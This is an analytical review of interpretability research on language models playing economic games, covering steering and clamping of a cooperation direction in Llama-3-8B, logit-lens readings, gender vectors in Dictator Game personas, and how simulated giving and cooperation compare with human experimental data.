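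Neither study shows that the model uses the direction when nobody mentions generosity. Patching shows that the features help carry the effect of "generous" and "selfish" from the prompt to the gift. The gift of 46.4 per cent under the neutral prompt could depend on something else, such as a tendency to answer 50 whenever a fair-sounding number is needed. Researchers could test this by removing the features under the neutral prompt to see whether the gift changes, and by checking whether neutral prompts with a higher reading along the altruism vector lead to larger gifts.

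A trait vector may also change more than the trait it is named after. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five vectors, including ones for persistence and attitude to risk, on five measures of behaviour. Every vector mainly made the model act on its own more often instead of asking the user. The persistence vector raised this autonomy measure by 1.29 standard deviations and the persistence measure by only 0.52, so testing persistence alone would have missed the larger effect. A direction that detects a trait well may also be less effective at steering it. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells in which directions for the Big Five personality traits were good probes but weaker steering vectors.

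Trait vectors could still help explain the small gender difference in Ma's game. Researchers could build an altruism vector from dilemmas that mention neither gender nor the rules of the game, then measure how strongly the hidden states of female and male personas project onto it. If female personas project more strongly, and removing the altruism component closes the gap in giving, the gender label probably affects giving partly by making the persona more altruistic. This test would be more informative than Ma's comparison with the decision vector.

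## A cooperation direction that depends on the wording of the game

A generosity vector can seem to transfer between games because the games share answers, such as the numbers 0 and 50. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the answer is a word, "Cooperate" or "Defect", so a vector could change the choice by making one of the words more likely. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, found a direction in Llama-3-8B that can shift the model almost completely towards either word. They call it a cooperative direction, but their control experiments suggest that the name is too broad.

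### Play in the named game

Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can score more by switching alone. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure how far play is from this equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (both always defect) to 2 (both always cooperate).

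Under direct prompting, which asks for one word without any reasoning, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of every run and scored 2.00. Llama-3-8B scored 0.045 on average, so it cooperated in about one round in 50. But when Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step first, it always defected.

The models may cooperate out of self-interest rather than kindness. The prompt tells the model to maximise its own total over many rounds, and two copies that always cooperate earn 150 points each, compared with 50 if they always defect. The small model's defection isn't clear evidence of strategic skill either, because it could be following a hint in the prompt, which names the game and adds "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal" (meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other).

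### Reading a decision layer by layer

To see how the choice develops inside Llama-3-8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens. It takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U \, \text{norm}(r^{(\ell)})\bigr).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Cooperate" scores 1 and "Defect" scores 3 at some layer, the probability of cooperation, considering only these two words, is 12 per cent. If a later layer changes the scores to 4 and 1, the probability rises to 95 per cent.

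Llama-3-8B leans towards defection for most of its 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rises to 0.952 at layer 30, the second-to-last, before falling to 0.393 in the final output. The first version of the paper concluded that language models compute the Nash action and then suppress it.

The early layers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The lens assumes that a hidden state is in the format the output layer expects, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that intermediate states may be organised very differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that rare words dominate the lens's predictions in early layers, so those predictions are hard to trust. Comparing only two words hides this problem, because their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100 per cent even if the lens gives both words extremely low probabilities. The lens is also sensitive to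 small choices in the code. For the two largest models, the first version skipped the normalisation step at intermediate layers and applied it twice at the last layer.

The late swing doesn't come from the training that turned the model into an assistant. In the base model, which hasn't had that training, cooperation peaked near 0.99 and never fell back.

These internal experiments used plain text with invented game histories instead of the games' chat format. The model's final probability of cooperation was 39 per cent on this text, but it cooperated about 2 per cent of the time in the actual games. The lens results therefore describe a somewhat different decision from the one in the games.

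### Steering and clamping

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then intervened along the cooperative direction in two ways. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, steering adds $\alpha u$ to the hidden state, as in the earlier studies. Clamping, like affine editing, replaces the state's component along $u$ with a fixed amount $c$:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \langle r, u \rangle u + c\,u.$$

With $u = (1, 0)$, clamping at 2 turns the states $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 4)$ into $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$. This removes the difference between them along $u$, which steering would preserve. The researchers steered at every token position in layers 20, 22 and 24, but clamped only the final position in layer 22.

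Steering and clamping both had large effects. Steering coefficients of −5, 0, 10 and 40 gave cooperation probabilities of 0.5, 38, 82 and 95 per cent. Clamping at −30 reduced the probability to zero, and clamping at 30 raised it to 93 per cent. A dose response like this from two different interventions looks like strong causal evidence. Ma's grid of injections in the Dictator Game showed nothing similar.

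But the probabilities compare only "Cooperate" and "Defect", and neither was the model's most likely output. Without intervention, its most likely continuation on the sample prompts began "Please respond with your answer". Clamping at 30 changed this to "Please make a decision, and we", which is fluent but not a move in the game. Steering at −20 or 40 produced strings of non-Latin characters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos therefore limit their claims to the relative probabilities of the two words. To show that the direction controls how the model plays, they would have to steer it in the games' chat format and count its moves.

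In the Stag Hunt, adding the cooperation vector also moved the model away from the cooperative choice, hunting a stag, and towards hunting a hare. Two players who both hunt a stag get 4 points each. A player who hunts a hare always gets 3, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing.

### New samples and random vectors

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recomputed the direction from three new sets of prompts, each time as a difference vector at layer 22. They also tested three random vectors of the same length. The table gives the probability of cooperation as a percentage, which was about 39% without intervention.

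| Vector | Steering at −5 | Steering at 10 | Steering at 40 | Clamping at −30 | Clamping at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 82.1 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Re-extracted, set A | 4.1 | 12.0 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Re-extracted, set B | 1.8 | 46.4 | 99.8 | 2.0 | 50.6 |
| Re-extracted, set C | 2.5 | 17.9 | 99.7 | 3.4 | 20.6 |
| Random 1 | 73.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 78.6 | 11.1 |
| Random 2 | 12.8 | 68.4 | 15.7 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
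| Random 3 | 56.6 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 85.8 | 3.8 |

The three re-extracted vectors were almost identical to one another, with cosines of at least 0.979, but their cosines with the original were between −0.011 and −0.016. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so the original vector is no closer to the re-extracted ones than a random vector would be. The new vectors also had different effects. At a coefficient of 10, two of them made cooperation less likely than it was without steering, and all three clearly favoured it only at 40. Clamping them at 30 was far less effective than clamping the original.

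Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the random vectors as erratic and inconsistent in sign, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. The first and third made cooperation steadily less likely as the coefficient rose from −5 to 40, so reversing them would make it steadily more likely. Clamping the third moved cooperation by 82 points, almost as much as the original vector's 92.5. The original still has the widest range, but a random direction can produce much of what looked like an effect specific to cooperation. Three random vectors are too few to show how unusual the original is, but a few hundred would settle this and be easy to test.

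Two unrelated vectors can have the same effect because many directions in the hidden state don't affect the output of later layers. Adding a component along one of these directions changes the vector but not the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses this argument to prove, for small interventions, that steering results alone can't single out one vector as the representation of a trait. In its experiments, two methods of computing vectors for traits such as politeness produced vectors with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the steered texts scored similarly. But two vectors with no effect would also score similarly, so the match is informative only if both vectors changed the text.

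### Results that the method guaranteed

The paper's probes are another case in which we can learn little from a near-perfect score. One probe scored 1.000, but its two classes were separable by construction. For example, if one class has histories of mutual cooperation and the other has histories of defection, a search for the word "Defect" would also score 1.000. Probing for a gender that the prompt states has the same problem.

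In the first version, a probe recovered the opponent's last move with 95.9 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 54.8 per cent at the last, while accuracy for the Nash action never exceeded 56.1 per cent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos interpreted the fall as later layers using up the information, but they have since withdrawn the decodability result. Their interpretation would be doubtful even if the measurement were sound, because a layer can use information without erasing it, and a linear probe can fail to detect information that has changed form.

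Another of the first version's findings came from a coding error. The code never switched off the five attention heads being tested, so the choice stayed exactly the same, and the researchers took this as evidence that no small group of heads causes the cooperation. They now switch off a whole layer first to confirm that the measurement responds. Injecting the framing vector would be a similar check on Ma's method.

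### Neutral labels

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the wording of the game in steps. The cooperative tendency persisted when they rescaled the payoffs but disappeared when they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. Rescaling the payoffs is a weak test of strategic understanding, because a model that ignored the numbers and reacted only to the words would also pass. The result with neutral labels suggests that the words matter more than the structure of the game.

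Llama-3-8B was also sensitive to the game's name. When it always gave its most likely answer, it cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds in the named game and 100 per cent in the unnamed one. Its logit-lens curve was the same in both games, with a late swing towards cooperation, so that swing can't explain the difference in behaviour.

In a broader test, the four models played 48 games with random payoffs. The prompts called each game a "Two-Player Decision Task" and randomly labeled the actions "Circle" and "Square". Six of the games had the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the average distance from equilibrium.

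| Model | Named Prisoner's Dilemma | Six neutral dilemmas | All 48 neutral games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The order reverses between the named game, where the 8B model was closest to equilibrium, and the neutral dilemmas, where it was farthest. Two players choosing at random would score about 1 in a dilemma, so the model's 0.84 doesn't show a general ability to find the equilibrium. Its scores in the six dilemmas ranged from 0.19 to 1.92, although all six had the same structure. The neutral prompts also left out the hint about the equilibrium and used different payoffs, so these games alone can't isolate the effect of the labels.

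Other research finds that context matters. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), most models chose the Nash action in 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that consisted only of payoffs, and were more cooperative when the prompt described a situation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions "Blue" and "Yellow" for this reason. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) provides a counterexample, as Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5 per cent of its money in a Public Goods Game and 94.0 per cent when the prompt described a community project. But a community project is hardly a neutral context, so cooperative wording could explain both figures.

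Lekeas and Stamatopoulos observed play and applied the lens with neutral labels but did not steer, so it is unknown whether their vector would favour the cooperative action under another name. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test on translation and other word tasks. They kept the task fixed but swapped which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer to match the swap in 93 per cent of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 70 per cent. The steering vector's effect did not reverse with the labels, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

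The same test would work for cooperation. In half the prompts "Blue" would mean cooperating, and in the other half "Yellow" would. A vector for cooperation should favour "Blue" in the first half and "Yellow" in the second. A vector that favours the same colour throughout represents something else. A quicker check is to apply the model's output matrix to the vector, which gives a score for each word. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that a vector's effect depends largely on which words score highest. If "Cooperate" is near the top, the vector may be acting mainly on the word.

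### Varying the cues for gender

The same question applies to Ma's gender vector. Every persona states its gender with the label "male" or "female", so the vector might represent gender or only those words in that part of the prompt. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that difference vectors can pick up even the length or answer format of the prompts. Randomising age and the rules of the game can't separate gender from its label, because the two always change together.

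A vector can depend on the prompt's format even when it represents a seemingly abstract concept. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) computed vectors for relations such as "opposite of" from examples in different formats. Among the vectors with the strongest causal effects, those from open questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the open-question vector raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 points, while the multiple-choice vector instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from model components chosen for consistency across formats made "sweet" more likely in every case, but their effects were generally weaker.

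A gender vector, like a gender probe, should therefore be tested with cues that weren't used to build it. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) checks a female–male direction by using it to predict the gender associated with first names in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Names and pronouns also need separate tests. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) first changes both together, turning Dominic into Dominique and "he" into "she". It then uses the name Alex Wilson throughout and changes only the pronouns. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) deletes names and explicit gender terms from stories and checks whether a probe can still identify the main character's gender.

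Different cues may well give different results, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) states. Van Koevering and Field could tell from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states whether a writing style was associated with women or men, and this was about as easy with a female sign-off name as with a male one. A model can thus have separate signals for writing style and name, though researchers call both gender.

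In the Dictator Game, researchers could compute one vector from personas labelled "female" and "male", another from pronouns and a third from first names, then test each on personas described with the other two cues. If the label vector changes giving only when the prompt contains the labels, it represents the word "female" in a profile rather than gender. A stricter test would mark personas with the letters K and M, explain that K means a woman and M a man, and reverse the meanings in half the trials. A gender vector should separate the personas by what the letters mean, while a vector for the letters would separate them in the same way in both halves.

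## What the internal measurements say about human behaviour

Even if a gender vector passed all these tests, it would be evidence about a language model. We would still need data from people to know whether women and men divide money as the model's personas do. Ma accepts this, claims only internal representational validity, and leaves external sociological validity to studies that compare models with people.

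Ma advises researchers that if a model represents a concept weakly, simulations that rely on that concept are unlikely to be faithful. Ma also expects steering to bring simulated behaviour closer to human behaviour, and suggests that steered panels of simulated viewers could predict a film's ticket sales.

Neither kind of validity guarantees the other. A program could read the word "female" or "male" and then pick a gift at random from a list of gifts made by real people of that gender. Its gifts would match the human ones even though it had no general representation of gender. A model could also represent gender clearly and use it in every decision, yet have its simulated women give less than real women do.

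Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, compared internal activity directly with human data. They asked five open models how a person with certain demographic attributes would judge a text, such as how toxic or polite it is, and compared the answers with those of real people. They also measured how many of each model's most active neurons were active only when the prompt described the person. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the most of these specialised neurons, but demographic prompts improved its agreement with people the least. Having more specialised neurons was associated with better agreement only when an attribute's subgroups, such as women and men, mostly reacted to the same words in the same way.

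Adding more attributes to the description didn't help either. Agreement was usually best with one to three and fell when the prompt included all of them. Counting neurons is a crude measure, since some may respond to the extra words rather than to the person described. Still, a model can have a strong internal response to a demographic label without simulating people realistically.

### How much women and men give

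In his 2011 meta-study of dictator games, Christoph Engel found that people give away about 28 per cent of the money on average. *Are women more generous than men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2021) used raw data from 53 papers and found the same average for gifts to an anonymous person, but 48 per cent for gifts to a charity.

Ma's published figures imply that Llama-3.1-8B gave about 37 per cent in trials where the dictator could only give, which are the fairer comparison with human giving. The model's overall figure of about 32 per cent looks close to the human one, but it includes trials in which the dictator could also take money. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a reanalysis in which the option to take significantly affected giving, contrary to Engel's conclusion.

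The size of the gender gap in human giving is less certain than the size of the average gift. The evidence on the gap includes the two meta-analyses and *Gender differences in dictator giving* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a large laboratory study of 1,161 people.

| Human data | How much more women give, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bilén and colleagues, anonymous person | 2.3 |
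| Bilén and colleagues, charity | 10.9 |
| Bilén and colleagues, both combined | 4.0 |
| Engel's meta-study | 5.8 |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, with controls | 7.5 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Engel relied on reported results, and researchers may be more likely to report a gender difference when it is significant. Bilén and colleagues requested raw data, including data from experiments that had never been analysed for gender. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues controlled for age, personality, reasoning ability and emotions, so their figure doesn't measure the same thing as a simple difference between averages.

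The gap also varies between experiments. For gifts to an anonymous person, Bilén and colleagues estimate that the true gap has a standard deviation of 3.3 points around its average of 2.3. If the gap follows a bell curve, men are more generous in about a quarter of experiments. Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović (2022), in *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game*, analysed 136 experimental conditions and also found women more generous on average. But in South Africa, and when giving to close friends and family, women gave less than men.

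In other games, the difference between men and women can disappear or reverse. *Sex differences in cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 272 results from social dilemmas, found no significant overall difference. *Sex differences in trust and trustworthiness* (2020) found that men send more money than women when the experimenter will multiply it, as in the Trust Game. A model that always made women more generous would therefore not match how people behave.

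Single experiments are a poor benchmark for such small differences. Bilén and colleagues calculate that the median study of gifts to an anonymous person had only a 9 per cent chance of detecting the average gap. With 50 women and 50 men, chance typically moves the measured gap by about five points, twice the average gap. A researcher who adjusted a model to match one such study would mostly be fitting noise.

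### Understanding, stereotype or chance

Ma's baseline estimate for gender is close to the human average. Female personas were about five percentage points more likely than male personas to give $10 of the $20, so the average share they gave was about 2.5 percentage points larger. In human experiments, women gave a share 2.3 points larger than men did.

This match could easily be a coincidence. The 95 per cent interval for the model runs from about −2 to 6 points, which includes zero and three of the five human figures in the table. Ma's earlier study tested ten models and many persona traits, which gave many more chances for a match. Four of those models had a significant gender effect in the human direction, but reporting only those four would make the models look more realistic than they are.

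Even if the effect is real, it could come from a stereotype. People of both sexes expect women to be more altruistic, and a model can learn this from text without learning how women behave in experiments. In the standard Dictator Game, women do tend to give more, as the stereotype predicts, so a model that matches this result could have learned either the stereotype or the behaviour.

Situations where human behaviour differs from the stereotype that women are kinder would be more informative. A model that has only learned the stereotype should make women more generous than men to close friends too, and should have them send more in the Trust Game. A model that reproduces human behaviour should reverse the gap in both cases. Even a reversed gap could be recall, since the 2020 and 2022 meta-analyses appeared before Llama-3.1-8B and may be in its training text. Researchers could rule this out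 by using human experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained.

### The effect of meeting the recipient

Steering gender also seemed to change the effect of meeting the recipient. Ma suggests the model may have learned the link between gender and social distance seen in humans, although an unusually high baseline is a simpler explanation.

The human pattern wouldn't explain the change even if it were real. It concerns an interaction, meaning that social distance affects women and men differently. To look for one in the model, Ma would need a regression such as

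$$\log \frac{P(\text{gift})}{1 - P(\text{gift})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F + \beta_2 M + \beta_3 F M + \text{other variables},$$

where $F$ is 1 for a female persona and $M$ is 1 if the players will meet. The interaction is $\beta_3$, which Ma's regressions leave out. They estimate only one effect of meeting for all personas, and a change in that effect after steering doesn't show that it differs between women and men. The recipient is also a stranger in every trial, so meeting afterwards is not the same as being a friend or relative.

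Ma also cites a human study, *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game* (Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha, 2017), that described the same possible payoffs as either giving or taking. Women were more generous than men in the taking version but not in the giving version. If the model had learned how gender interacts with context, steering gender might also have changed the effect of framing, but Ma reports that it rarely did so significantly. The comparison isn't exact, because Ma's taking version adds a new option instead of just rewording the old ones.

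The human evidence for such interactions is also mixed. *Prosocial behavior and gender* reanalyses an experiment with 663 participants in which some recipients learned that the money came from a game. Women appeared to react more than men to this change, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.378). Because there are human findings on both framing and social distance, researchers can easily find one that fits whichever coefficient changes.

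### Flattening and calibration

Ma also discusses an objection from Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) to using models in place of human participants. Models can misportray a group by describing it as outsiders see it instead of as its members see themselves. They can also flatten a group, making its members seem too similar, because they favour the most probable answers.

Flattening is a serious problem for simulations of giving, since most of the variation is within each gender. The average gap between men's and women's gifts to an anonymous person is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so gender explains roughly 0.25 per cent of the variation between people. A simulation could reproduce that gap exactly and still miss nearly all the variation in what people give.

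Ma recommends calibrating the model by adjusting the steering coefficient until its behaviour matches human data, but warns that this calibration is only approximate and doesn't prove that the model is equivalent to people.

The arithmetic shows why this warning is necessary. Suppose the average gift is $m_0$ without steering, and each unit of the coefficient $\alpha$ adds $k$ percentage points. To reach a human average of $m_H$, the researcher chooses

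$$\alpha = \frac{m_H - m_0}{k}.$$

If the model gives 20 per cent and people give 28, an altruism vector that adds 4 percentage points per unit closes the gap with a coefficient of 2. A vector that only makes the answer "50" more likely, and adds 1 point per unit, closes it with a coefficient of 8. Almost any vector that affects the gift could be scaled to do the same, so matching the human average is not evidence that the model decides the way people do.

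To validate the simulation, researchers have to predict data that they didn't use to fit it. For example, they could calibrate one coefficient for overall generosity and another for the gender gap on gifts to an anonymous person, then keep both fixed and predict gifts to a charity. The average gift should rise from 28 to 48 per cent and the gender gap from 2.3 to 10.9 points. There is no reason to expect the larger gap from a vector that only favours the number 50. A correct prediction wouldn't prove that the model uses the same mechanism as people, but it would rule out many simpler explanations.

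Calibrating the average doesn't fix flattening either, because adding the same vector to every female persona shifts them all in the same direction and needn't make them more varied. Researchers could give each persona a different coefficient to reproduce the human spread, but they would then need to test whether the right personas are generous in the right situations.

### Group averages and individual decisions

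*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated players with people in a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Each player in a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with all their neighbours or defect. The experiment used two networks, a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 players with between two and 16. In a control version of each network, the neighbours were reshuffled every round.

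They tested nine open models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its average cooperation in the lattice was closest to that of the human players. Its cooperation, like theirs, fell over the first rounds and then levelled off. The table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
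| Lattice | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The researchers chose Llama 4 because its averages roughly matched the human ones, so that agreement is unsurprising. The spread between players, which played no part in the choice, was much too small in three of the four networks. In the uneven network, identical players cooperating at random at the average human rate would have matched the distribution of individual human behaviour better than Llama 4 did.

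The simulated players also followed different rules from people. People's cooperation depended roughly linearly on how many of their neighbours had just cooperated, but in the lattice this relationship reversed for simulated players who had just defected. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with random ones often brought the spread closer to people's, but the rules still differed. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also tried adding a gender to the prompt, and the overall results stayed the same. This is consistent with the absence of an overall gender difference in human cooperation, but a model that ignored gender would also give the same results.

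Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, gave three models detailed profiles of 522 Koreans and asked the models to predict whether each person would attend a concert or exhibition, and how much they would pay. The models predicted every answer correctly for fewer than 5 per cent of people. This is a strict test, because the models had to get the exact price right.

The models did better at predicting which traits affect people's choices, but some of the scores are misleading. In one test, Llama-3.2-90B matched the human data in 83 per cent of cases on whether a trait had a significant effect. The score was high because most traits had no significant effect on either people or the model. None of the traits that were significant for people were significant for the model.

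### Hidden states that track real people

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, trained a model on individual differences instead of demographic labels. They collected about 260,000 decisions from 601 people, who each completed several of twelve tasks, including gambles, learning tasks, and social tasks such as the Public Goods and Ultimatum Games. They then trained Qwen3-8B to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

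They tested the resulting model, Cross-Centaur, on people it hadn't seen in training. As a control, they replaced each person's earlier choices with someone else's. This made the predictions worse in all four categories of task, so the model was using information about the individual. But the benefit was small for social tasks, where the right person's choices raised the typical probability that the model gave to the actual answer from about 33 per cent to 34 per cent.

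The researchers also trained probes on the hidden states to predict tendencies they had measured in people, such as attitude to risk. These labels come from what people did, whereas Ma's gender label comes from the prompt. The table compares the original Qwen3-8B with Cross-Centaur when the earlier choices came from a different task.

| Tendency measured in | Earlier task in the same category | Earlier task in another category |
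|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 58% → 63% | 57% → 61% |
| Risk and delay | 53% → 75% | 44% → 48% |
| Categories and estimates | 53% → 57% | 53% → 63% |
| Social tasks | 60% → 61% | 57% → 55% |

Training clearly improved the probes for risk but hardly changed those for social behaviour, which are the most relevant to generosity. The probes are small neural networks, so their success doesn't show that a tendency lies along a single direction. Asano and colleagues didn't steer the model, so their study doesn't show whether changing the hidden states would change its predictions the way real differences between people do.

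Their data would allow a new test of Ma's gender vector, because participants reported their gender but the descriptions of their choices don't mention it. Researchers could compute a female–male vector from persona prompts in Cross-Centaur, then check whether women's choices produce hidden states further along it than men's. They would need about 1,570 people of each gender, compared with roughly 300 in the dataset, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the human gap in giving.

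### Which models researchers can test

Choi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's behaviour with people's, but they couldn't have probed or steered the model because its weights aren't public. Most experiments on personas and economic games that examine models' internals have used open-weight models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters.

Ma expects the method to work on other models with a residual stream, but researchers would have to recompute every vector, because training data and architecture can change where a model represents gender and how strongly gender affects the model's choices. One architectural difference is that some models send each token through only a few of many specialised subnetworks. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with people for each model, since the nine models that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested cooperated at very different rates in the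 same game.
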